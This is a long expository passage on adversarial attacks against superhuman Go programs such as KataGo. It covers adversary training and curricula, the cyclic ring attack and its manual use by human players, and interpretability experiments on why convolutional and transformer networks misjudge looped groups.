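The adversary starts from random weights partly because gray-box access doesn't let the attacker copy the victim's weights. Random weights also encourage the adversary to explore unusual strategies, whereas a copy of KataGo might just become a slightly better Go player. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from KataGo's weights, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other adversaries had clearly improved. It might have improved later, but the result fits their view that the starting point strongly affects which strategies training finds.

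In other games, an adversary that starts as a copy of the victim can still learn to beat it. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) used the victim's weights as the starting point for its adversary to make training easier, and the adversary learned to exploit the victim in Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game.

### Searching against a known opponent

Ordinary tree search uses the formula given earlier, called PUCT, to choose which move to explore. On the opponent's turn, it still takes the move probabilities from its own network, so it models the opponent as a copy of itself. This is correct in self-play but wrong when the opponent is a different program.

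The adversarial version has a separate rule for each player:

- **Adversary's turn:** follow the move with the highest value of the same formula.
- **Victim's turn:** run the victim's network on the position and draw a move at random from its probabilities.

The averages and counts in the formula leave out positions where it is the victim's turn, unless the game has ended there. The adversary's network never trains on the excluded positions, so its estimates for them would be unreliable.

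Suppose a trap wins unless the victim finds one reply, and the victim's network gives that reply a probability of 5 percent. An ordinary search that rates the reply as strong will concentrate on it and reject the trap. The adversarial search will give the trap about a 95 percent chance of winning. This helps explain why an adversary can beat KataGo but lose to a novice, since the novice may play the reply that KataGo is unlikely to play.

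### Three ways to predict the victim

Sampling moves from the victim's network leaves out any tree search the victim does. Wang and colleagues compared this method with two more accurate ones.

| Method | How it predicts a reply | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Runs the victim's network once | Close for a victim without tree search | Lowest |
| Symmetry-averaged | Averages the network's output over rotated and reflected boards | Matches KataGo's default behavior without tree search | Up to 8 times as much for each prediction |
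| Recursive | Runs the victim's whole tree search | Matches the victim, apart from random choices | Multiplied by the victim's visits |

With full simulation, an adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 would need roughly 2.5 million simulated visits per move, so the team trained with the sampled method. Symmetry averaging did not improve the final ring adversary's results.

Full simulation helped the pass adversary, which had trained only against victims without tree search. Against KataGo with 8 visits, it won 15 percent of games with the sampled method and 88 percent with the recursive method. But at 16 visits, even the recursive method won only 8 percent. Predicting the victim's moves more accurately can't help much once the victim searches enough to avoid the trick.

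The ring adversary sometimes lost because it mispredicted KataGo's moves. If its search predicts that KataGo will leave a surrounded group undefended, it may delay capturing the group, which gives KataGo an extra turn to save it. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. Kellin Pelrine found that in five of those losses, the adversary had been certain to win before it made a mistake.

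The team replayed those five positions with the recursive method. Simulating 10 victim visits produced the correct move in two positions, 100 visits in three, and 100,000 in all five. The sampled method repeated all five mistakes, so luck probably doesn't explain the improvement, although five positions are a small sample and the team chose them because the adversary had gone wrong. Simulating 100 visits adds only about 60,000 visits per move, compared with the million that KataGo was using. A rough simulation of a strong victim can therefore be worth the extra computation.

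The team also proposed training a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves the victim makes after searching. Choosing moves with this copy would take about as little compute as the sampled method, but the attacker would need the victim's weights to make it.

### Raising the difficulty gradually

A network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo, so it learns little from the results. KataGo's training code helps because it also trains the network to predict other things, such as who will own each point on the board, which it can learn even from lost games.

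The main solution is a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers published *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The ring adversary began against a small, early checkpoint and worked through 11 of them, none of which used tree search. Wang's team then gave the strongest checkpoint 2 visits, then 4, and so on up to 131,072. The adversary moved on when it won more than half its games, or more than three quarters in the later stages.

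Those later stages took a lot of computing power because the victim examined so many positions before each move. Training the adversary took less than 2 percent as many games as training KataGo, but 14 percent as much computing power.

An adversary can fail to learn when its first victim is too strong. In the early version of the Timbers experiment in chess, the adversary beat an AlphaZero program that had trained on 50,000 batches of data, but failed against versions trained on 100,000 or more. It started from random weights and never beat the stronger versions, so it had no successful games against them to learn from.

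Large jumps in difficulty can also stall training later. Tseng and colleagues moved one adversary straight to a new victim with 64 visits. It won 3 percent of its games and showed no sign of improving. Starting against that victim at 4 visits worked better. With another adversary, even an increase from 4 to 8 visits was too large, so the team added one visit at a time.

What an adversary learns early in a curriculum may not help it later. An attack that beat the earliest KataGo checkpoint worked poorly against later ones, and the ring adversary had to replace its strategy during training.

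### How training goes wrong

An adversary can settle on a mediocre strategy and stop improving even though a much better one exists. Tseng's team hardened a version of KataGo against attacks, then trained several adversaries against it. One reached an 81 percent win rate when the victim had 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, and its progress stalled. Another, with about five times as much total training, won 59 percent at 4,096 visits. The first adversary's plateau was therefore due more to its training run than to the victim's strength.

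It is also hard to know when to stop training. The original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), then suddenly found a strategy that worked against victims using much more tree search.

Adversaries can exploit flaws in the training setup as well as weaknesses in the victim. In one of Tseng's runs, the adversary learned to prolong games to the 900-move limit. The software then scored the unfinished board, so the adversary could benefit from a position it would have lost if play had continued. When the team counted every such game as a loss, the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59 to 22 percent. They then made the penalty larger than the one for the heaviest normal defeat, and the share fell to zero.

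The victim may also play differently in training than in the final test. KataGo plays slightly worse with its default training settings than with its match settings. In one run, this helped make the opponent's win rate about 14 percentage points higher in training than in testing. Tseng's team fixed this by using the match settings for the victim during training.

The adversary may also learn the quirks of one checkpoint. As the pass adversary trained against the strongest KataGo network, its win rate against an older and weaker network fell to about 22 percent. When Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against the older network instead, its win rate against the strongest network fell. Testing on several checkpoints helps distinguish a weakness of one network from one that many share, though an attack that fails against another network may only need small changes to work.

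Giving the adversary more tree search doesn't always help. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the ring adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits. More than 600 brought no gain and may have made it worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that its strategy doesn't depend on looking further ahead. Extra visits also didn't help the pass adversary against KataGo with 8 visits, but predicting the victim more accurately did.

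### Why the result is only a lower bound

*Exploitability* measures how much a player loses by facing its worst possible opponent instead of a perfect game on both sides:

exploitability = v* − v(victim, best response)

Here v* is the victim's average result if both sides play perfectly, and the second term is its average result against a best response. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each color equally often, then v* is 0.5. If a trained adversary wins 65 percent of its games, the victim averages 0.35, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.15. A best response would do at least as well as the adversary, and perhaps much better.

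In small games, researchers can calculate the true best response and measure how far a learned one falls short. Timbers and colleagues did this for Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where their learned neural-network adversaries achieved between 86 and 97 percent of the true value. In a simplified form of Texas hold'em, which is larger than either game, they achieved 99 percent against a player who acted at random but only 69 percent against one who always called. An older method that used hand-written poker knowledge achieved 65 percent against the random player and 99 percent against the one who always called.

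Different methods miss different weaknesses, so it makes sense to run several and keep the best result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of systems with many interacting agents, does this with three adversaries that start from different points and use different methods. The resulting figure is still a lower bound, but usually a tighter one than a single adversary would give.

The bound applies only to the victim that the adversary played. The Diplomacy study trained its adversary against a network that imitated a search-based program, and the adversary scored at least 42 percent, about three times an equal share among seven players. This score sets no lower bound for the original program, which the researchers thought was almost certainly less exploitable than the imitation.

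Even an exact measure of exploitability would be of little use in a game like Go. Timbers and colleagues point out that a program that always resigns and a strong program with one hidden losing line are equally exploitable, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find a winning strategy. By that measure, the pass attack was much easier to find than the ring attack, taking about 20 GPU-days compared with 2,223. These figures are upper limits on the difficulty, since a better training method might find the same weakness with less computing. An earlier checkpoint of the ring adversary, trained with about half as much computing, already won 94 percent of its games against the hardened KataGo with 4,096 visits.

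## The cyclic attack on superhuman Go programs

The ring adversary's method, which Wang's team calls the *cyclic attack*, takes most of a game to carry out.

### A typical game

The Go expert on the team analyzed a game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary, as White, opened with poor and unconventional moves. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 percent before move 10, and a strong human in Black's place would also have been well ahead.

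At move 20 the adversary began to build a small, compact group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. Elsewhere the adversary played near the edges and left the center to Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo often doesn't respond to moves in an area where it is already strong.

Black's stones gradually joined into a ring around White's dead group, called a cyclic group. From move 74, the adversary, playing White, took more than 100 moves to surround the ring from the outside. If White could capture the ring, the white stones inside would no longer be dead.

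Black could have saved the ring at any time before move 189 with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might find. After that the ring had no escape, and Black had no chance of recovering in the 109 moves that followed.

In most of its losses to this attack, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, long after the last chance to prevent it. In some games, the estimate swings back and forth first. The adversary's estimates are less extreme and change more slowly.

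A human opponent could easily mistake KataGo's failure to defend the ring for a sign of strength. 羊城晚报's report on Shin Jin-seo's match says that when an AI leaves an unsettled group alone, its opponent can be almost certain that the AI has a reply ready. This trust in the program may help explain why players took so long to find the attack.

The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, the adversary had produced a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four games, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group. These escapes don't show that KataGo had detected the danger, because the same moves were ordinary ways to finish a game it was winning.

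The adversary loses heavily when its attack fails. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page of sample games on the project's website, lists ten games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

### How the attack developed during training

The expert also reviewed games from different stages of the adversary's training. The early wins followed no plan that a person could recognize. By about 220 million training steps, the adversary had learned to lure KataGo into building a large group with few liberties. The adversary left many stones around this group that KataGo could capture immediately. KataGo would often fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and then lose both.

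This strategy worked well against strong networks without tree search, but it won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Rings were a minority of its targets until around 270 million steps, when they became the main target. The adversary began to beat KataGo consistently at 4,096 visits only near 500 million steps, after it had learned to set traps further in advance.

One early, weak KataGo checkpoint resisted the 220-million-step strategy better than the stronger networks did. When it was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves. Some of them happened to save the large group, which shows that a model can survive an attack without understanding it. The expert compares the checkpoint's play to that of human beginners, who defend at random because they can't tell when a defense is necessary.

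### Win rates and cost

The table shows how the finished adversary, using 600 visits a move, did against the strongest KataGo network of 2022.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No tree search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary had trained against the version of KataGo with the passing repair, and its results against that version were similar. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without tree search and 95.7 percent of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

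The last two rows are less precise than the others. The gap between 82 and 72 percent is only five games out of 50, so it could easily be due to chance, although both figures are clearly below 97.3 percent. Ten million visits also take over an hour per move, even on high-end home hardware. To finish these games in a reasonable time, the team had to split KataGo's search across 10 parallel threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. For a fixed number of visits, more threads usually make a program play slightly worse, so KataGo might have done somewhat better with a single thread.

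The adversary used about 14 percent as much training compute as KataGo, and the true share may be smaller because the team's figure for KataGo is a lower bound. The second half of the adversary's training compute raised its win rate at 4,096 visits by less than two percentage points. It was already winning 65 percent of its games at 4,096 visits when it had used 4.7 percent as much training compute as KataGo.

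After all this training, the ring adversary was still a novice by human standards, at around 17 kyu. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the pass adversary by much more, so the ring adversary is probably somewhat better at ordinary Go.

The attack also needs a large board. The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 to the full 19 by 19, but it built rings and won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger.

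### What more tree search changes

The falling win rates suggest that tree search helps KataGo judge rings, but there are other possible explanations. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it uses more visits. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, whether or not they can recognize it.

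To distinguish between these explanations, the expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each that it could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more visits in those positions, so that neither the adversary's predictions nor KataGo's tendency to form rings could affect the result.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
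| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

More tree search improves KataGo's judgment of these positions, but the positions came from an older version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The five positions that KataGo still misplayed with a billion visits came from games it had lost with a million visits.

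The team also found that the finished adversary's traps become inescapable more moves before a capture. They sampled 25 of the older adversary's wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 25 of the finished adversary's wins against KataGo with 10 million. In each game they counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the earliest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves for the older adversary and 8.4 for the finished one, a difference that would arise by chance about 1 time in 70.

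Looking two moves further can make a search much larger, because the number of continuations multiplies at every turn. If the search considered five moves at each turn, for example, it would have to examine 25 times as many continuations. KataGo's search is more selective than that, but the number of possible continuations still multiplies as it looks further ahead.

With enough search, KataGo appears able to avoid short traps. In six of the games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture was only three moves away. KataGo found a winning move in five of these positions with 500,000 visits or fewer, and in the sixth with 2.5 million. None of the 25 games at ten million visits had a trap shorter than five moves. Some of this difference comes from selection, since KataGo would have avoided the shorter traps and won those games. Wang and colleagues conclude that tree search is a useful partial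 defense, but that an adversary can train to get around it.

### Other Go programs

The team also ran the adversary, without retraining it, against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits a move and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF. These counts are too small to show which of the two programs is more vulnerable.

The rates are low, but an ordinary player at the adversary's level would almost certainly lose every one of these games. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team calculated that a player who won 3.5 percent of games against the top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, enough for a place in the world's top 250. Yet this adversary loses to a novice. Its wins also came from capturing rings, which is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the win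 rate alone.

The adversary was also at a disadvantage in these games because its search used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so it kept preparing for replies that Leela Zero and ELF didn't make. The low win rates therefore don't show that these programs judge rings better than KataGo does. David Wu, who had already seen both programs misjudge cyclic groups, wrote in the same discussion that MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's design, misjudges them too. He thought the win rates differed mainly because the adversary had trained against KataGo and not against the others, though differences in style might also make some programs less likely to build rings.

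### Playing the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who learned the attack from the adversary's games, used it without computer help during play. According to *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the public server KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won games after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones.

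One of his games against KataGo with 100,000 visits shows how the trap works. By move 36 he had placed the inner group. By move 95 he had made closing the ring around that group KataGo's best move, so building the ring was not itself a mistake. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of the stones in that part of the board could escape.

His encirclement could work even with defects. In the game with nine handicap stones, it had many at move 141, and the program could easily have made the ring safe or captured important white stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227.

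Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games when it used 4,096. The adversary won only 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero, although Leela Zero used up to ten times as many visits in those games. A person who understands the attack can adapt it to a different opponent, while the adversary kept predicting KataGo's replies even against Leela Zero. Other players have since used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, FineArt and Sai.

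Few people could copy Pelrine's attack, though. According to the forum explainer, he is about 6 dan and most readers would fail if they tried it. The attacker has to keep the inner group useful, stop the ring from escaping and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described a similar method on a livestream. According to the Chinese news post *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026), Ke said people can now beat the best Go programs by playing the fool. He explained that researchers had set a very weak AI against a strong one, and people then found they could do the same. They play chaotic moves, the program follows along passively, and it slowly loses, even with nine extra stones. Ke said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this bug at the time.

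The post's account of the weak AI and the nine stones matches the work of Wang's team, but it doesn't mention rings. That omission makes the explanation misleading, because chaotic play alone doesn't work. The team tested simple programs that played random moves, filled the board from the edges or mirrored KataGo's moves, and none did well once KataGo had even four visits a move. The adversary's opening looks foolish, but the adversary wins by later surrounding and capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. Ke's claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since later programs with a similar design share the weakness, but the post offers no evidence from AlphaGo itself.

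### Whether the programs were ever superhuman

The forum explainer argues that if strong human players can reliably beat the best Go programs, those programs are probably not superhuman. Wang and colleagues still call them superhuman because the programs beat the best humans in ordinary play.

In 2022 there was fairly little direct evidence that KataGo was superhuman. The team's estimate of its strength relied on a chain of comparisons that began with ELF, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. That record is statistically consistent with a true win rate as low as 83 percent.

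Shin's match in 2026 provides more direct evidence. He won the second game, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to the Korean news report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). KataGo had previously dominated professionals even when they received two stones, according to a Korean newspaper cited by 观察者网. So the world's best player needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary play, while an amateur who knew the attack could give a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still win. They faced different versions of the program, but that could hardly explain the gap.

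KataGo was therefore superhuman against opponents who played normally, but a strong amateur who knew about its weakness with ring-shaped groups could beat it. The explainer is right that KataGo's record against professionals didn't justify the stronger claim that no human could beat it.

One commenter objected that people had not really beaten KataGo, because a computer had found the strategy for them, using up to 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's training. The explainer's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers, and that nobody credits the computer with the win when a player uses an idea it found. The commenter still thought it a borderline case if the preparation involved millions of queries to a copy of the opponent. This dispute is about who deserves credit for the discovery, not how reliable KataGo is. Once the games were public, Pelrine and others could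 win without running a search of their own.

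## Working out whether a failure shows a missing concept

Lost games alone don't show what KataGo's network computes, or whether it has one fault or many. To find out, researchers need to test a hypothesis specific enough to be proved wrong. David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed the most detailed hypothesis about the ring weakness.

### Counting liberties around a loop

KataGo's network is *convolutional*. It is a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers at each point on the board with those at the points next to it. Information about a stone therefore travels mostly one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. To count a long group's liberties, the network has to relay partial counts from stone to stone.

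In Wu's example, a stone receives a count of three liberties from its eastern neighbor, adds its own one liberty, and passes a count of four to its western neighbor. It also relays a separate count from west to east. If the group has ends, even if it branches, each count stops growing once it has covered every stone in its direction, and the total is correct. But a loop has no end, so the count returns to stones it has already passed and adds their liberties again.

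As an illustration (not a measurement of KataGo), take 12 stones with one liberty each, arranged first in a line and then in a ring. At every step, each stone passes along the count it has received plus its own liberty, in both directions. Its estimate for the group is its own liberty plus the two counts it has received. On the ring, each direction contributes one more liberty at every step, so after t steps

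estimate = 1 + 2t

On the line, the counts run out of stones and the estimate can't exceed 12.

| Passing steps | Estimate near the middle of the line | Estimate on the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 12 | 13 |
| 11 | 12 | 23 |
| 20 | 12 | 41 |

The correct answer is 12 for both shapes. After 20 steps, the estimate for the ring is more than three times the correct answer. A program using this estimate would predict that the ring wins a capturing race against a group with 20 liberties, but the ring would lose.

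Counting the empty points next to a group of stones correctly requires keeping track of what has already been counted. Wu compares two definitions that a network might learn. The first is the number of different empty points next to the group. The second starts at one stone, adds the empty points beside it, and does the same for each neighboring stone without returning to the stone it just came from. The first is mathematically neater, but the second is easier to compute because it doesn't require a record of every stone already visited. Programmers often make the same mistake when they forget to check for places the program has already visited, so their code works on branching structures but fails on loops.

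Posting as lightvector, Wu added that the same procedure could overcount eyes as well as liberties. He doesn't expect small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, to cause trouble, because a few layers are enough to recognize the whole shape and such loops are common in training games. He says a notable large loop comes up in professional play only every few years, and usually makes the Go news.

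Two features of KataGo complicate this account. Some of its layers also pool information from the whole board, and hand-written code supplies liberty counts as an input. Pooling alone doesn't identify which liberties belong to which group, but the counts should help. For the account to be right, the network must rely on its own faulty estimate of a large group's strength despite having the counts. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that the account is broadly right, but acknowledged that he had no direct confirmation.

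### Breaking the loop with one stone

One forum participant doubted that miscounting fully explained the error, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this success helps to isolate the cause. He had edited many of the positions that KataGo misjudged so that the surrounding group no longer connected back to itself but the group inside remained trapped, and the error went away. Whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the trapped group made no consistent difference.

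These edits produce *minimal pairs*, two inputs that differ as little as possible, with the suspected trouble in only one of them. Wang and colleagues built three such pairs:

- In a simple position they made by hand, they swapped the colors of two adjacent stones.
- In a position from a game that a team member played against KataGo, they changed the color of one stone.
- In a position based on one of their adversary's games, they moved one stone by one point.

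Each change opened the loop but did not alter the best next moves, which groups would live or die, or the liberty counts. The score stayed the same in two of the pairs and changed by at most one point in the other, which didn't affect who was winning.

In the first two pairs, the ring was already doomed, so the correct evaluation is practically the same for both boards. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently, so at least one of the two evaluations must be wrong. Wu's edits suggest that the wrong one is the evaluation of the closed loop.

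Minimal pairs can rule out explanations that a lost game leaves open. A full game against the adversary contains strange openings, crowded boards and a lopsided score, any of which might cause the network's error. Both boards in a pair share these features, so the features can't explain why the evaluations differ. Three pairs are too few to estimate how often an open loop restores a correct evaluation, but Wu's edits covered more positions and gave the same result.

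### What changes inside the network

Wang's team then compared the network's internal numbers, or *activations*, on the two boards. The main KataGo network of 2022 had about 40 layers, each with 256 *channels*. A channel is a grid of 19 by 19 numbers, one for each point on the board. The team ran the network without tree search to study only its immediate evaluation.

At layer 26, the activations of two or three channels differed across the entire board depending on whether the loop was open or closed, while most other channels changed little. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern.

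The team also held the board fixed and compared nine checkpoints of the network, the last two from after KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training. On a board with a closed loop, the newest checkpoint differed from the 2022 network mainly in the same channels at layer 26. Training on rings had therefore changed the network in much the same place as opening the loop did.

As a control, the team moved an irrelevant stone in a fourth pair of boards, where the loop was already broken. The channels showed no unusual response, so they don't react to just any small edit.

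This is good evidence that the channels are connected to the error, but they may not cause it. The older and newer checkpoints begin to differ gradually after about layer 11 and more clearly from around layers 16 to 22. The mistake could start in those layers and become most visible at layer 26.

The channels might also record the result of the faulty judgment. If one of them represents how safe the network rates the large group, it would change whenever that rating changed, whatever procedure had produced the rating. In the third pair, the ring was safe whether or not it was closed, and the channels responded more weakly, which fits this reading. Wang and colleagues suggest that the false impression of safety adds less when the group really is safe.

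The experiment also did not test double counting itself. That would require finding the activations that carry a liberty count and checking whether they keep growing from layer to layer on a ring but level off on a line. To test whether the layer-26 channels cause the error, a researcher could copy their values from the open-loop board into the network while it evaluates the closed loop. If the evaluation became correct, the error would have to pass through those channels.

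### Whether convolution is to blame

ELF, Leela Zero and the other programs known to misjudge rings also use convolutional networks, so a plausible cause was the way these networks pass counts between neighboring points. But Wu said he had no idea whether a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, would do better at Go.

In a transformer, every point can draw on information from any other point within a single layer, so counts don't have to pass along a chain of stones. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer *vision transformer*, a version for images and similar grids, only on games it played against itself, so it couldn't have learned the error by imitating a convolutional program.

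The transformer reached about the level of the best professionals with 32,768 visits. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, reports that the transformer also won two of three games against professionals. But the original ring adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5 percent of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, a new version of the adversary won 78 percent of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a ring.

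This shows that the weakness can arise without convolution. It doesn't refute Wu's account of what KataGo computes, because a transformer could learn a similar faulty count, or another rule that fails on the same positions. The transformer had also learned a second weakness found in convolutional programs. It fell behind in the Flying Dagger opening in the professional game it lost, and it had never trained on the extra positions that KataGo received.

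Another experiment suggests that architecture may still affect the error's severity. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with a hybrid that had transformer layers between convolutional ones. (This Wu is Tai-Lin Wu, not KataGo's creator.) Both were trained on a million games between strong human players. Each network played 720 games against the ring adversary, starting from positions where a ring was already on the board. The adversary's success rate was 70 percent against the convolutional network and 24 percent against the hybrid.

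The lower figure probably understates how vulnerable the hybrid is, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to the hybrid. The adversary that beat Tseng's transformer in 2.5 percent of games did far better after more training.

Ju and colleagues also measured how well each network predicted who would end up owning the ring. They used mean squared error, with 1 as the correct answer for Black and −1 for White. The hybrid's error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. A network that always answered 0, meaning "undecided", would have an error of 1. So the hybrid was much more accurate than the convolutional network, but on average it did no better than a network with no information about the ring's owner.

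### Rarity, look-ahead and network size

Self-play doesn't seem to be necessary for the error, although Tseng and colleagues suspected it once convolution had been ruled out. The convolutional network in Ju's experiment learned entirely from human games and still misjudged rings. It was a weaker program, so its losses alone prove little, but it also predicted the wrong owner for the captured stones. Self-play games and human games both contain very few large rings whose survival is in doubt.

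Training didn't correct the error because ring positions are rare in natural games. Wu adds that KataGo's evaluations of many ring positions changed dramatically within two months once a few tenths of a percent of its training games started from such positions. If ring positions had been nearly that common in natural games, the network would presumably have learned from them already.

However, rarity doesn't explain which error the network makes. A network could overestimate the safety of an unfamiliar shape, underestimate it, or give an uncertain estimate. KataGo consistently overestimates the safety of its own threatened rings, as Wu's double-counting hypothesis predicts, so rarity and double counting are complementary explanations.

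Another suggestion, that KataGo can't look far enough ahead to see the capture, helps explain why tree search fails to correct the mistake, but not why the network makes it. Opening the loop in a minimal pair leaves the liberties and the best moves the same, so the capture is about equally far away on both boards. If distance were the problem, the network should misjudge the open version too, but its evaluation changes even without tree search.

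Network size is also a weaker explanation. The main KataGo network has 40 blocks of layers and 256 channels. Before the retraining, a larger one with 60 blocks and 320 channels lost all 50 of its games against the adversary with 200 visits. Wang and colleagues also found that, once ring positions entered the training data, networks of several sizes improved at about the same rate for a given amount of data. If lack of capacity were the main obstacle, the larger networks should have improved faster.

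The transformer misjudged rings even on 11 by 11 boards, where groups are much shorter and easier to take in, which supports the same conclusion. Tseng's team do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem, and a correct count may well require more capacity than a faulty one. Existing networks may be large enough to learn the correct count, but rings are so rare that learning it may bring too little benefit.

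### One wrong algorithm or many rough rules

Any clear counterexample refutes the claim that a network follows a general algorithm, but it doesn't show that the network contains only a loose collection of heuristics, with one rule for corners, another for crowded boards, and so on. The faulty liberty count is a heuristic too, but it is a single compact procedure that works on groups of almost any size and shape, so a network that used it would be systematic even though it would sometimes be wrong.

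If KataGo uses one faulty count, it should fail on large loops wherever they are on the board and whatever surrounds them, but succeed on even very strange groups that don't form a loop. If it instead uses a loose collection of rules, its results should be patchier, with some loops judged correctly because they happen to match a familiar pattern.

Suppose the faulty-count explanation gives a 95 percent chance of failure on each new ring, while the loose-collection explanation gives 50 percent. If a tester builds ten rings and the network fails on all ten, that result is about 600 times as likely under the first explanation ((0.95 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 613). This assumes the ten results are independent, so ten near copies of one position would provide much less evidence. The 50 percent figure is also hard to justify, because the loose-collection explanation is vague enough to fit almost any result. The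 faulty-count explanation is preferable partly because it gives definite predictions.

The evidence favors a compact cause for KataGo's error before its retraining. One stone can switch the error on or off, and several independently trained programs make the same mistake. It would be a surprising coincidence if unrelated sets of rough rules all failed on loops.

But another compact rule also fits. Loops often do make groups safer, as two-headed dragons and the examples in *False eyes and snakes*, a web page on Go theory, illustrate. A network might have learned from such cases that looped groups are generally safe, without counting anything. Both rules lead to overconfidence about rings, but double counting should inflate the estimate more when the ring has more liberties to count again, while a general rule about loops should add roughly the same amount of confidence however many liberties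 the ring has.

Some evidence also points to separate rules. Before the adversary converged on attacking rings, it won by attacking large groups, most of which had no loop, so KataGo had at least one other fault in judging liberties. Wu found that some kinds of ring position were harder to learn than others during retraining. Tseng's team found that what a network learned from one kind of ring carried over unevenly to other kinds. A network might start with one faulty procedure and learn exceptions to it during retraining, so a diagnosis of the original network may not hold for the retrained one.

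A counterexample can support part of an interpretability researcher's account while refuting another part. Suppose a researcher found that KataGo relays liberty counts between connected stones, and concluded that the network computes the number of liberties. KataGo's failures on ring-shaped groups would refute that conclusion, but they would support the finding about the relay, because the relay explains the failures.

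### A concept that is absent or unused

A model can also fail when it has the relevant knowledge but something prevents it from using that knowledge. Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion. For example, someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows that the right form is "swam".

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to AI. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support, so their clumsy hands hide what they know. By contrast, researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech taught one sign language, and it still failed to learn the grammar. With that obstacle removed, it was more reasonable to conclude that the chimpanzee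 lacked the ability.

Some odd errors by image classifiers are more like the babies' case. One network labeled a pattern of stripes and swirls "crossword puzzle", which makes more sense given that it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When researchers gave people the same kind of restricted choice, the people tended to pick the network's answer more often than chance.

A temporary obstacle is an unlikely explanation for KataGo's mistake. In some positions, even a billion visits didn't correct it, which counts against the most obvious obstacle, lack of time to search. The minimal pairs also show that KataGo can handle almost the same board without the loop.

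They leave open whether the network lacks a correct count or has one and ignores it. A *probe* can help distinguish the two. Researchers freeze a trained network and train a small extra output to predict some fact from its activations. Ju and colleagues did this for ladders, the diagonal chases described earlier. They used more than 1.6 million examples from human games, half of which ended in escape. The probe correctly predicted the outcome for 59 percent of test ladders from the convolutional network's activations and 80 percent from the hybrid's. They counted any uncertain answer as wrong.

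The hybrid's activations therefore contained more usable information about ladders. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose its moves. A probe may also fail because it is too weak to extract information that is present. The same method could test whether KataGo's activations contain a correct liberty count for rings. If they did, the error would come from how later layers use the count.

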